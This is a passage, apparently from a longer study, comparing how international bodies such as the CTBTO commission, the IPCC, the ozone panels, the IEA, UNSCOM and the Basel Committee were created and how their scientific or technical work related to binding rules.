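NAN's *CTBTO calls for global commitment to end nuclear-ban testing*, a Nigerian news agency report, gives the count of stations and laboratories, and CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives the staff and budget figures. States that have not ratified the treaty also take part. China had another of its stations certified in 2025, and the United States has contributed software. Their participation improves the network, but it also means that a government can receive the data without ratifying.

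The commission depends on voluntary cooperation in other ways. Only 42 of the 89 states due to host stations or laboratories have agreements in force that give the commission legal privileges such as exemption from customs duties. By the end of 2025 it had collected about 84 per cent of that year's contributions, down from about 95 per cent a year earlier. The signatories froze the budget for 2026. The European Union has expressed concern about the freeze and urged states to pay their arrears, according to *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, 2026).

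The biggest gap is on-site inspection. The network can detect explosions equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT or more, about three per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. According to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, Robert Floyd, who heads the commission's staff, has acknowledged that confidence is much lower for smaller explosions. In February 2026 he responded to reports of possible tests of a few hundred tonnes on 22 June 2020 with a CTBTO statement that the network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. The suspected explosions were too small for the network to detect reliably, so the lack of a detection could not show whether they had happened.

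If the treaty were in force, a member could ask for inspectors to visit the suspected site. They could go only if at least 30 of the 51 members of the executive council voted in favour, a much harder condition to meet than the one for a challenge inspection by the OPCW. Until the treaty is in force, the commission can only practise inspections. From 10 October to 20 November 2026, about 250 experts, some of them acting as inspectors, took part in an exercise in Namibia with some 150 tonnes of equipment, according to Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026). The commission had held similar exercises in Kazakhstan in 2008 and Jordan in 2014.

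The OPCW's preparatory commission had the same limits. It could train inspectors and write their manuals, but no state had to declare its weapons or admit an inspector until the convention entered into force. A preparatory commission can prepare for the permanent organization and, if states are willing, collect and share data. It cannot use powers over states that depend on the treaty being in force, and states can leave its unfinished rules for the permanent organization to settle.

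A commission that has nothing to build spends most of its time drafting. The UN General Assembly created one in 2024 for the high seas treaty, which governments adopted in June 2023 to protect marine life outside national waters. It met in April and August 2025, and one of its tasks was to draft an agreement with the Global Environment Facility, a fund that pays for environmental projects in developing countries. The draft in the United Nations' *Arrangements with the Global Environment Facility* (2025) still had alternative wordings on whether the treaty's members could ask the fund to reconsider a project. Once the commission finishes the text, the fund's council must consider it, and only the first conference of the treaty's members can adopt it on their behalf.

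The high seas treaty required ratification by any 60 states. It reached that number two years after opening for signature and entered into force on 17 January 2026. Its members must hold their first conference within a year of that date, so the commission, like the one in The Hague, has had to work to a deadline.

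## The climate panel, the ozone assessments and the treaties that followed

Governments can create a scientific panel much faster than a weapons inspectorate, because a resolution of an existing organization is enough. Two UN bodies set up the IPCC this way in 1988, and four years later 154 governments signed a convention on climate change. The IPCC is the most important precedent for people who hope that a panel can lead to regulation. Treaties also followed scientific assessments of the ozone layer and acid rain, but other panels led to no new binding rules.

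### From Villach to a panel of governments

In October 1985 the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Council of Scientific Unions, a non-governmental body, hosted an international group of scientists in Villach, Austria. The group concluded that the first half of the twenty-first century could bring a larger rise in temperature than any in human history, and urged scientists and policymakers to start examining possible responses. The basic theory was old, but *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*, a history by US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) officials Hecht and Tirpak, stresses a newer finding. Gases other than carbon dioxide were adding so much to the effect that warming equivalent to a doubling of carbon dioxide could arrive by about 2030.

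The three hosts responded in July 1986 by creating the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, and each named two experts to it. The group had no budget, no defined list of questions and no duty to report to any government. Agrawala (1997) reports in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* that one observer compared its members to private consultants to the heads of the three organizations. Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist and member of the group, said it had "no money and no muscle". A private foundation paid for two workshops in late 1987, where participants proposed that governments limit warming to 0.1°C per decade. Agrawala doubts that the science could support such a general threshold and adds that deciding how much warming is tolerable is a value judgment. The group last met in 1990.

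Mostafa Tolba, the head of UNEP, wanted a climate treaty. He had just overseen the negotiation of a convention on the ozone layer, and UNEP's 1985 long-range plan already called for one on climate. After the Villach conference, he wrote to George Shultz, the US secretary of state, urging the United States to act.

Officials from several US agencies discussed the letter in 1986, and most of them opposed negotiations. The dominant view in the Reagan administration was that the evidence was inconclusive and action would be expensive. The Department of Energy objected that government officials had not prepared the Villach report. Agrawala suspects some rivalry, since the department was running its own assessment and competing for the same scientists. The EPA and the State Department supported a convention but suggested that governments first carry out a joint scientific assessment.

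The agencies compromised by proposing an "intergovernmental mechanism" to assess the science. Hecht and Tirpak report that some agencies saw this as a way to "buy time", while others expected it to build agreement for a treaty, as scientific assessments had done for ozone. The Americans also wanted WMO to share control of the new body with UNEP, because they did not want Tolba to dominate climate policy as he had dominated the ozone talks.

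WMO's executive council called for the mechanism in June 1987, and UNEP's governing council agreed soon afterwards. In March 1988 WMO invited governments to join. Delegates from thirty countries attended the first session that November, elected Bolin chairman and set up three working groups. Britain led the group on the science, the Soviet Union the group on impacts and the United States the group on possible responses.

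Michael Oppenheimer, an environmental campaigner and scientist who took part in the 1987 workshops, thinks the Reagan administration miscalculated. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, he writes that it supported the panel partly to stop activist scientists like him from setting the agenda, and probably expected a more representative group to take years to reach a conclusion. But the workshops cannot have prompted the original decision, because WMO had already passed its resolution by the time they met. Nor can a well-publicized conference in Toronto in June 1988, which called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The evidence for the wish to buy time is better, since Hecht and Tirpak worked in the US government and Hecht helped to design an early version of the panel. But their account also shows that some of the panel's American sponsors hoped it would lead to a treaty.

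### What government control cost and gained

Member governments approve the outline of each IPCC report, nominate authors, review the drafts and elect the bureau that oversees the work. Scientists write the chapters, and governments then approve the summary for policymakers line by line, by consensus.

This gives every government a chance to weaken the text. Oil-exporting states have pressed for more emphasis on uncertainty, while small island states have wanted stronger warnings. When governments met in Sundsvall, Sweden, in August 1990 to approve the first report, they finished at four in the morning, a day late. A British diplomat recalled delegates gathering at the front of the hall to shout at each other. Agrawala finds that the summaries are vaguer than the statements from Villach or Toronto but easier to defend scientifically.

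Governments can also influence who runs the panel. In 2002 its chairman, Robert Watson, lost his bid for a second term. The Bush administration opposed him because he had advocated action on climate change. Other members opposed him because no one from a developing country had yet held the post. The political scientist Peter Haas sees the panel's whole design as an attempt by governments to regain control of an issue that scientists had pushed up the agenda too quickly. Hughes, in *Governments*, a study of how states behave inside the panel, doesn't fully accept this view but doesn't think it can be dismissed. She also found that some countries have much more influence than others. At a session in South Korea in 2010, ten countries made 64 per cent of the interventions from the floor.

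Government scrutiny has occasionally caught a real problem. In July 1995 governments refused to approve a report on the economics of climate change that valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Agrawala thinks critical reviewers may have been ignored.

The main gain was that governments took the findings seriously. Bolin argued that many developing countries would not trust an assessment unless their own scientists and policymakers had taken part. The number of countries taking part from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, rose from 14 at the first session to 98 in 1995, helped by a fund that paid for their experts to travel. Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired most of the negotiations on the climate convention, said membership had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate. Officials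 who had approved a summary word by word also could not easily dismiss it later.

According to *Origin and Design* (2022), a history of the climate panel's creation, the panel involved governments more deeply than any earlier large scientific assessment. The advisory group of 1986 shows what might have happened without that involvement. Its members were eminent and independent, but governments hardly knew what it was doing.

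### From the first report to the 1992 convention

The panel's scientists concluded in 1990 that, without changes in policy, global temperatures would rise faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. That December, the UN General Assembly accepted the panel's report and created a committee to negotiate a climate convention. Hecht and Tirpak write that the report triggered the negotiations.

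But people were calling for a treaty before the panel existed. UNEP had called for a convention in 1985. In late 1988, as the panel began work, Malta asked the General Assembly to have the panel suggest elements for a treaty. The report probably made it easier for hesitant governments to begin talks that others already wanted.

For its first two years the panel also did some of the negotiators' work. Its working group on responses, under an American chairman, discussed what a convention might contain, and UNEP and WMO planned to develop the group's ideas in a small task force. Brazil and Mexico distrusted this arrangement because few developing countries had taken part in the panel's first report. They also thought climate change was not only a technical question but one of economic development. They pressed for the General Assembly to take over the negotiations, and the United States eventually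 agreed. After that, the panel assessed the science and a separate committee negotiated.

*A Brief History of the Framework Convention on Climate Change* counts five sessions of this committee between February 1991 and May 1992, with more than 150 states taking part. The main dispute was about cutting emissions. European governments wanted binding targets and dates, but the United States refused. Senior White House officials were still not convinced that the evidence justified the cost. President Bush's economic advisers had estimated that switching to cleaner energy could cost between $800 billion and $3.6 trillion by 2100, but a congressional agency thought the country could cut its emissions by about 30 per cent within 25 years at very little cost.

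Bush would not promise to attend the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro until he was satisfied with the text of the climate convention. In April 1992 British and American officials drafted a deliberately convoluted paragraph that encouraged industrialized countries to return to their 1990 level of emissions by 2000 without obliging them to. The committee adopted the convention on 9 May. The panel's findings had helped persuade governments to negotiate, but American fears about cost and the other governments' wish to include the United States determined the content of this central clause.

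Ripert later said that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the panel. He was in a good position to judge, though he had also chaired one of the panel's committees.

| | IPCC | Climate convention |
|---|---|---|
| First serious proposal | 1986, by US agencies | 1985, in UNEP's long-range plan |
| Agreed text | June 1987, WMO resolution | May 1992 |
| Entry into force | None needed | March 1994 |
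| First operational act | First session, November 1988 | First conference of its members, March 1995 |

### Kyoto and Paris

The convention was a framework treaty, so binding targets needed a further agreement. At their first conference, in Berlin in the spring of 1995, its members decided to negotiate one. Only after that decision did the panel publish its second report, which contained the much-quoted line that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence".

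The report did help later, when Tim Wirth, the chief American negotiator, used it to argue that governments should stop debating the science and commit to a binding treaty. *Climate Science and National Interests*, published in Issues in Science and Technology before the final round of talks in 1997, names growing scientific confidence and the new American willingness to consider binding cuts as two developments that had changed the negotiations. The growing scientific confidence contributed to that willingness, but the United States had also changed presidents in 1993.

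Industrialized countries accepted binding targets in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997 that would cut their combined emissions by about 5 per cent from the 1990 level. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any such treaty that left out developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate, and it entered into force in 2005 without the United States.

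The panel also worked with the OECD to develop the comparable methods that countries had to use to report their emissions under the convention. Without a common way of counting, governments could not have checked whether a country had met its target.

Governments did not take on stronger obligations as the scientific case grew stronger. The panel shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 2007, the year of its fourth report, but governments failed to agree on a new treaty in Copenhagen two years later. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country chooses its own target and must report on its progress, but has no legal duty to reach it. This suited the United States, where binding targets would probably have needed the Senate's approval, and large developing countries, which did not want others to set limits for them.

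Politicians also set questions for scientists, as they did at Paris. Small island states won a reference to limiting warming to 1.5°C, and governments then asked the panel to study what that would involve, which it did in a 2018 report. Warrilow (2017), who advised the British government on climate science from 1988 to 2016, writes that science started the policy debate and then influenced it.

### Ozone panels with a treaty to serve

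In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, were destroying the ozone layer. UNEP set up a committee in 1977 to coordinate research and review the findings. Governments began negotiating in 1982 and adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985. The convention required them to take "appropriate" measures and cooperate on research, but did not limit any chemical. A separate resolution, introduced by the United States, asked UNEP to start talks on a binding protocol.

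Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. An international assessment by scientists from NASA, WMO, UNEP and other bodies followed in 1986. In September 1987, before scientists had settled what was causing the Antarctic hole, governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrialized countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

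Scientists identified this problem, so their work clearly contributed to the treaty. But the United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and American manufacturers preferred worldwide rules to further restrictions that applied only to them. Few companies made the chemicals, and substitutes seemed possible. Agrawala argues that in 1985, when governments adopted the Vienna Convention, the evidence on climate change was at least as strong as the evidence on ozone. But no coalition of influential governments wanted a climate treaty, and any serious response would affect the energy supply of entire economies.

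The permanent ozone panels came after the binding rules. The protocol requires its members to review their controls at least every four years, using reports from expert panels. The first panels, on science, environmental effects, technology and economics, reported in 1989. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to phase out CFCs by 2000, and two years later in Copenhagen they moved the date to 1996.

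Members of the Montreal Protocol can act quickly because they don't have to ratify tighter limits on chemicals it already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that includes most developing and most industrialized members can adopt the new limits, which then bind every member. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which members do have to ratify. The protocol's assessment panels report on a fixed schedule, before a meeting that has the power to act on their findings.

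The London agreement depended on money as well as science. Developing countries wanted a fund to help them switch to substitutes. Two of Bush's senior advisers opposed it as a costly precedent, and the talks nearly collapsed. Bush changed the American position after appeals from the head of the EPA and from leading industrialists.

### Measuring acid rain across Europe

European governments had followed a similar sequence for air pollution. Scandinavian scientists suspected that sulphur from British and central European chimneys was acidifying their lakes. In 1977 countries from both sides of the Cold War started a joint programme that measured pollution and calculated how much of it crossed each border. Their Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution followed in November 1979 and took effect in 1983. Like the later Vienna Convention, it required no specific cuts.

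Détente helped, since the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had proposed East–West cooperation on the environment. According to Agrawala, the science at that point was probably much weaker than climate science was in 1985. West Germany resisted binding cuts until about 1982, when reports of dying forests at home changed its position. In 1985, twenty-one states signed a protocol to reduce sulphur emissions or their flow across borders by 30 per cent. Britain, the United States and Poland did not join.

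The monitoring programme mattered more in the next round of negotiations. By 1994 governments could combine its data with maps of how much acid different soils and lakes could tolerate. They used computer models to work out where cuts would do the most good, and the new sulphur protocol gave each country its own target. Governments had accepted that emissions would have to be cut before scientists gave them this way to divide the cuts.

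### The radiation committee

In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The next month the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear tests. Eisenhower saw no advantage in a separate ban, but his government had to respond to the fear of fallout.

United Nations records show that the United States submitted the memorandum that put the effects of radiation on the General Assembly's agenda in 1955. The Press' *Atom Fallout Dangers* (1955) reported that a US senator had already argued that proposing an international study would give Eisenhower a powerful psychological weapon against Soviet moves at a coming summit. India separately proposed an international commission. On 7 November, a UN committee unanimously adopted a resolution, co-sponsored by Britain, that asked for a scientific committee to collect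 and evaluate information, according to Hansard (1955), the record of the British Parliament. The General Assembly approved the resolution in December, and the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation held its first session the following March.

Some historians argue that the committee served to delay a test ban. American officials did see a political use for it. Shortly before its first report in 1958, Lodge advised Washington in *Telegram 1259 From USUN* to support the committee fully to calm "irrational fear" and defeat "alarmists". He also thought that dismissing the danger as negligible had become counterproductive.

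The committee may eventually have helped supporters of a test ban. UNEP's *Radiation Effects and Sources* (2016) credits the 1958 report with providing the scientific grounds for the partial test ban treaty of 1963. The findings plausibly added to public pressure, and the treaty did ban the tests that spread the most fallout. But the treaty came five years after the report, and in that time the superpowers stopped testing, resumed and came close to war over Cuba. Governments also had a reason besides low fallout to exempt underground tests, since they could not agree on inspections to detect them.

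The committee still has no power to make rules. Other bodies use its findings when they set radiation standards, but this has not guaranteed its funding. By 2002 its budget had fallen to about half its level a decade earlier, and it cancelled its annual meeting, according to Physics Today's *Radiation Assessment at Risk* (2002).

### Biodiversity and chemicals

Governments founded the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services in 2012 on the IPCC's model. They had already signed a biodiversity convention in 1992 and added binding protocols on genetically modified organisms in 2000 and on sharing the benefits of genetic resources in 2010.

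In 2019 the panel estimated that about a million species were at risk of extinction. Three years later the convention's members adopted global targets, including the protection of 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030. The panel's warning gave the negotiators a strong argument, but the targets are not legally binding. The high seas treaty of 2023 binds its members, but it came out of separate UN discussions that began in 2004, before the panel existed.

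Governments agreed in June 2025 to create a similar panel on chemicals, waste and pollution. Treaties on hazardous waste, trade in dangerous chemicals, long-lasting pollutants and mercury were already in force. The treaty on long-lasting pollutants has its own expert committee, which examines chemicals that governments nominate and recommends which ones to restrict, and the treaty's members then decide. The committee's work can lead to binding rules much more directly than the new panel's findings, which governments may use or ignore.

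### Did the panels cause the treaties?

Agrawala wrote his study for a Harvard-based research project that compared environmental assessments around the world. The project's researchers later concluded that an assessment is most likely to influence policy if its users find it relevant to their decisions, scientifically credible and fair in how it treats different countries and views. These qualities can conflict. For example, line-by-line approval makes the IPCC's work more acceptable to governments, but it slows the panel and exposes it to charges of political interference.

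Haas and Casey Stevens argue that science has more influence when it is more independent of policy. Hughes describes a rival approach, in which useful knowledge comes from scientists and officials working together while keeping their roles distinct. Scientists ran the early ozone assessments with little government involvement, and the assessments influenced negotiators, which supports Haas and Stevens. But independence did not make the climate advisory group of 1986 influential, and the same could happen to other bodies of individual experts, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI. Peter Usher, an adviser to Tolba, thought the ozone method could not have worked for climate because climate was a political issue from the start.

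| Problem | Scientific body | Framework treaty | First binding limits or protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| European air pollution | Monitoring programme, 1977 | 1979 | 1985 |
| Ozone | UNEP coordinating committee, 1977 | 1985 | 1987 |
| Climate | IPCC, 1988 | 1992 | 1997 |
| Nuclear fallout | UN radiation committee, 1955 | None | 1963 |
| Biodiversity | Panel, 2012 | 1992 | 2000 |
| Chemicals and waste | Panel, 2025 | None covering the whole field | 1989, on hazardous waste |

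The scientific body came before binding rules in the first four cases and after them in the last two. Even in the first four, the order alone is weak evidence that the body led to the rules. Alarm about a problem can lead governments both to set up a panel and to negotiate a treaty, in which case the treaty might have followed without the panel. On climate, UNEP wanted both a scientific assessment and a convention from the beginning.

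The IPCC involved far more scientists and governments than the early ozone assessments, but the ozone treaties set stronger rules. Governments agreed to binding cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals two years after the ozone framework treaty, and later to a complete phase-out of CFCs. After the climate framework treaty, they took five years to agree to modest emissions cuts, and the United States did not join. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the IPCC, because governments are likely to ask for more elaborate assessments when action would be expensive. Without the panel, the climate treaties might have been even weaker or might not exist. Still, the difference suggests that the cost of acting, and the number of powerful governments and companies willing to bear it, matter more than the quality of the panel.

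The evidence is firmer that scientific bodies help treaties work once governments have decided to have one. The IPCC's methods for counting emissions, the pollution data in Europe and the regular ozone reports all met a need that negotiators had already recognized. The ozone reports had the most effect on binding rules because the treaty required its members to consider them and gave members a quick way to act.

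None of these panels acquired the power to regulate. The IPCC came closest between 1988 and 1990, when one of its working groups discussed the contents of a convention. Governments then gave that task to a separate body.

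## Two bodies founded within months of a shock: the International Energy Agency and the Iraq weapons inspectors

Governments took years to found most of the treaty organizations described so far, but a crisis has sometimes made them act much faster. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which is unrelated to the IAEA, opened in November 1974, 13 months after Arab oil producers cut their output. The UN Special Commission on Iraq (UNSCOM) carried out its first inspection in June 1991, less than ten weeks after the Security Council decided to create it. Both had strong powers from the start. The IEA's founders secured these powers quickly by accepting a narrow membership, and the Security Council did so by imposing UNSCOM on a defeated country.

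### Oil importers without a working plan

On 17 October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Arab oil producers announced that they would cut production further each month until Israel withdrew from the land it had occupied in 1967. They also stopped deliveries to countries they considered pro-Israel, including the United States and the Netherlands. By January the price of oil had quadrupled.

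The OECD already had an emergency scheme for its European members. It recommended stocks equal to 90 days of consumption, but members held about 70 days' worth. Its rules for sharing oil in a shortage needed a unanimous vote to take effect, and nobody proposed a vote. The IEA's official history attributes this to a lack of information, trust in the market and fear of offending the exporters. Oil companies decided for themselves how to spread the shortage, and they spread it fairly evenly.

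The nine members of the European Economic Community also failed to cooperate. When the Netherlands asked its partners to share their oil, France and Britain refused, arguing that sharing would provoke the Arab states into extending the embargo. Italy and Belgium restricted exports of refined oil despite the common market. The European Commission proposed a joint energy policy in January 1974 and withdrew most of its proposals in May. *The Neglected Integration Crisis* (Schramm, 2023) attributes the failure to the members' unequal dependence on Arab goodwill and the lack of joint leadership from France and West Germany. These countries faced the same shock as the IEA's founders, so the shock alone cannot explain why the agency succeeded.

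### An American sponsor and a small group

The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, provided the leadership that had been missing. On 12 December 1973 he proposed an "Energy Action Group" of European countries, the United States, Canada and Japan. Ministers from 13 countries met in Washington from 11 to 13 February 1974. The United States offered to share some of its own oil in an emergency, which gave the other countries a reason to accept an arrangement that the United States would probably dominate.

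The United States also pressed the Europeans by suggesting that American troops might not stay in Europe if they refused to cooperate on energy. West Germany was the most vulnerable to this threat. According to the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, the German finance minister, Helmut Schmidt, said he would choose the United States over Europe if he had to. Jobert called his European colleagues traitors and refused to sign the main parts of the final statement.

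The other 12 countries went ahead without France and set up a group in Brussels to work out the details. Austria, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and Turkey joined them. The group met from March to November under two Belgian chairmen. The second, Etienne Davignon, then chaired the new agency's board for its first two years. Almost all the participants depended on imported oil and wanted protection against another embargo. The oil producers, who would have been much harder to satisfy, did not take part.

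### A home inside the OECD

The negotiators considered creating a completely separate organization, but the OECD could immediately offer staff, offices, legal status and expertise in oil statistics. Working through the OECD also made the agency look less like an alliance against the oil producers. But the OECD normally acted by unanimity, so countries outside the new agency could have obstructed its work.

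The group therefore wrote two documents. One was a decision for the OECD's council to adopt, which would create the agency as an autonomous body with its own board and voting rules. The other was a treaty among the agency's members that set out their obligations. The council's rules let a country abstain without blocking a decision or being bound by it. Until shortly before the vote, the negotiators could not be sure that France would abstain rather than veto. After a veto, they would have had to rewrite parts of the treaty to create a separate organization. On 15 November 1974 France, Finland and Greece abstained and the decision passed.

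Sixteen governments signed the treaty three days later, and the agency's board met for the first time the same day. The governments applied the treaty provisionally from then on, as far as their existing laws allowed, much as governments had done with GATT in 1948. *Agreement on an International Energy Program*, an entry in the Dutch treaty database Verdragenbank, shows that only Luxembourg and Japan ratified by the deadline of 1 May 1975. The treaty entered into force on 19 January 1976, ten days after the United States ratified it. Italy ratified in 1978 and Turkey in 1981. Without provisional application, the agency would have opened 14 months later and Turkey would have joined six years later.

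### Obligations from the first day

Members accepted three main obligations:

- **Stocks:** each country had to hold enough oil to last 60 days without net imports. The agency later raised this to 90 days.
- **Demand restraint:** each country had to have measures ready for reducing its oil consumption.
- **Sharing:** if supplies fell by 7 per cent, members had to share the available oil under rules in the treaty.

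The founders put the stock and sharing rules in a treaty because the OECD's voluntary stock target had failed and they wanted to avoid another paralysing vote in the middle of a crisis. If the agency's staff found that supplies had fallen far enough, sharing would begin unless a special majority of governments stopped it. The Chemical Weapons Convention later used a similar rule for challenge inspections.

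Most decisions required only a majority, which meant at least half of the members voting and 60 per cent of the weighted votes. Each country's weight depended partly on how much oil it consumed. The United States had the most votes but could not pass a decision alone. Members still usually looked for consensus, because outvoting a government could have made it less willing to share its oil.

Norway took part in the negotiations, but it had its own oil and did not want an automatic duty to share it. In February 1975 it signed a separate agreement that let it join in most of the agency's work and decide for itself whether to contribute in an emergency. This exception kept Norway involved without weakening the rules for other members, and the board declared that it set no precedent.

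### Why France waited until 1992

France feared that the United States would dominate the agency, and it wanted Europe to have a more independent foreign policy. It also needed the agency's protection less, because the Arab producers classed it as friendly and kept supplying it. By the end of 1974 it had made deals with six producers, including Iraq and Saudi Arabia, to trade industrial goods, weapons and nuclear reactors for oil.

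The French government preferred negotiating with oil producers to organizing consumers against them. When the agency opened, NZPA-Reuter's *New oil agency created* reported that France would press ahead with plans for a conference of oil producers, consumers and developing countries. That conference met in Paris between 1975 and 1977 but created no permanent organization. It included many more of the affected countries than the IEA did, but they had much less in common.

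France joined the IEA in August 1992. It had already taken part in the agency's emergency plan as a non-member during the Gulf War in January 1991, so joining was a smaller step than it would have been in 1974.

### From compulsory sharing to stock releases

The 7 per cent trigger was poorly suited to the next crisis. Supply disruptions between 1979 and 1981 caused serious trouble without setting off the sharing scheme. In 1981 and 1984 the board agreed on ways to respond to smaller shortages, including the coordinated use of stocks. It could do this without amending the treaty, so members did not have to ratify anything.

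The agency has mostly been used this way since. The IEA's *Oil security and emergency response* lists six collective actions: in 1991, in 2005 after hurricanes damaged American oil facilities, in 2011 during the Libyan civil war, twice in 2022 after Russia invaded Ukraine, and in 2026.

The release in March 2026 was the largest. War in the Middle East had nearly halted oil shipments through the Strait of Hormuz. Members met on 10 March, and the next day the agency announced that they had unanimously agreed to make 400 million barrels available, compared with 183 million in 2022 (Bloomberg, *IEA to Release Record 400 Million Barrels From Oil Reserves*, 2026). The United States promised 172 million barrels (Fuel Oil News, *IEA Countries to Release Oil Amid Middle East Conflict*, 2026). Each government submitted its own plan for releasing its share. The IEA (2026) expected members in Asia and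 Oceania to supply oil immediately and those in the Americas and Europe to start at the end of March.

Members could act this quickly because the treaty had already required them to build up oil stocks. In 1973, similar governments had smaller stocks and made no joint decision about using them.

### Inspectors in Iraq within weeks

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and a coalition led by the United States drove its army out the following February. On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms for a formal ceasefire. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range over 150 kilometres, and any means of making nuclear weapons. UNSCOM would inspect sites and supervise the destruction of what it found, and the IAEA would deal with the nuclear programme.

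Iraq accepted on 6 April, and the UN secretary-general appointed the 21 members of the commission later that month, with the Swedish diplomat Rolf Ekéus as chairman. An exchange of letters on the inspectors' legal rights took effect on 14 May, and the IAEA began inspecting the next day. The UN's *Chronology of Main Events* dates UNSCOM's first inspection of a chemical weapons site to 9 June, six years before the OPCW's first inspection.

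UNSCOM needed no treaty because the UN Charter already obliges member states to carry out the Security Council's decisions. It did need the agreement of the five permanent members. Unlike the Soviet Union in the atomic talks of 1946, none of them faced inspection, and all five voted for the resolution. Only Cuba voted against it, and Ecuador and Yemen abstained.

Iraq's consent was mostly a formality. It had just lost a war, foreign forces were still nearby, and the UN embargo on its oil exports would continue until it disarmed. Even so, it repeatedly tried to obstruct the inspectors. In late June 1991 Iraqi personnel fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from vehicles carrying uranium enrichment equipment. The Security Council sent a high-level mission to Baghdad, and on 5 July the mission reported that Iraq had promised immediate access and the right to stop vehicles.

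In September Iraq blocked a team that planned to use helicopters, and it held other inspectors in a car park for four days because they would not hand over documents about its nuclear weapons programme. The discovery of this programme later led governments to strengthen the IAEA's safeguards. In July 1992 Iraq kept inspectors out of its agriculture ministry for more than three weeks. That month, UNSCOM began destroying large quantities of chemical weapons and the plants that made them.

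### How the commission ended

UNSCOM depended on the Security Council to back it up when Iraq refused access. A chronology by the Washington Institute, an American think tank, describes the Council as responding with "diminishing vigor". By the late 1990s the permanent members no longer agreed. Russia, France and China wanted to ease the sanctions, while the United States and Britain wanted to keep up the pressure.

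In 1998 Iraq suspended new inspections and then ended all cooperation. In November it agreed to let the inspectors resume, but in December UNSCOM reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four days. UNSCOM never returned. Its reputation suffered further soon afterwards, when reports emerged that American intelligence had used the inspections to spy on the Iraqi government. UNSCOM had relied heavily on experts and intelligence lent by governments, which helped it start quickly but made it hard to prove its independence.

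In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission whose inspectors were UN employees, but Russia, France and China abstained. Iraq did not admit the new inspectors until November 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. They left in March 2003, just before the invasion. American-led search teams later found no stockpiles of banned weapons. The inspections and sanctions had therefore probably achieved more than the American and British governments believed, but UNSCOM had been unable to convince them.

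### What speed required and what it cost

| | International Energy Agency | UN Special Commission |
|---|---|---|
| First serious proposal | December 1973 | March 1991, in talks on ceasefire terms |
| Agreed text | November 1974 | April 1991 |
| Entry into force | January 1976; provisional application from November 1974 | No ratification needed; Iraq accepted in April 1991 |
| First operational act | Board meeting, November 1974; first collective action, January 1991 | Chemical weapons inspection, June 1991 |

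In both cases the United States pushed hard for the new body and could put pressure on reluctant governments. Few governments had to agree, and the states whose conduct had caused the crisis had no vote. Each time, the founders also used an existing organization that could make binding decisions. The UN General Assembly lacks that power, so its atomic energy commission, also founded within months of a shock, could only make recommendations.

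Each crisis gave governments a reason to act quickly, but governments also needed earlier technical work and experienced people to draw on. In the summer of 1973, before the embargo, OECD officials were discussing how to extend the European sharing scheme to the United States and Canada. In Iraq, the IAEA could send inspectors who had experience in other countries.

The IEA's founders gave up broad membership by limiting the treaty to OECD members. This excludes the main Arab producers, as well as China and India, which are now among the largest oil importers. The agency could still be useful without them because its members' oil stocks protected the members themselves. By contrast, a voluntary group could not have disarmed Iraq unless Iraq joined it.

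The Security Council solved that problem by imposing inspections, but few states are in Iraq's position, and the Council could hardly have imposed the same terms on one of its permanent members. UNSCOM's authority also depended on the permanent members continuing to agree, and the commission lasted less than nine years. The IEA's members had chosen their obligations and continued to benefit from them. Since November 1977 they have been free to leave on a year's notice, but none did in the agency's first two decades.

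## Informal groups that became standard-setters in finance

The IEA's founders moved quickly, but they still signed a treaty. In finance, regulators and governments have created international bodies without one. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets standards for banks, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets them for fighting money laundering, and the Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial regulation more broadly. None of them can order a government or a bank to do anything. Yet more than 100 countries adopted the Basel Committee's first capital standard, and about 200 have committed to FATF's recommendations.

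### A club of bank supervisors

In 1974 Bankhaus Herstatt in West Germany and Franklin National Bank in the United States collapsed. The Bank for International Settlements in Basel says in its *History* that the failures showed nobody was properly supervising banks' business abroad. At the end of that year the central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10) rich economies set up a committee of supervisors, which first met in February 1975.

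The Basel Committee's members came from 12 countries. They wanted to exchange information and get to know one another, and had no plan to harmonize their rules, according to *Basel banking supervisors and the construction of an international standard-setter institution* (Drach, 2018), which draws on central bank archives. In Basel they were only expert advisers to the central bank governors, but they "had real authority at home".

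The Basel Committee's first agreement, the Concordat of 1975, set out who should supervise a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries. Roughly, supervisors in the bank's home country would check that it was solvent, and those in the host country would check that it had enough cash to meet immediate demands. The committee kept the text vague to avoid a long negotiation.

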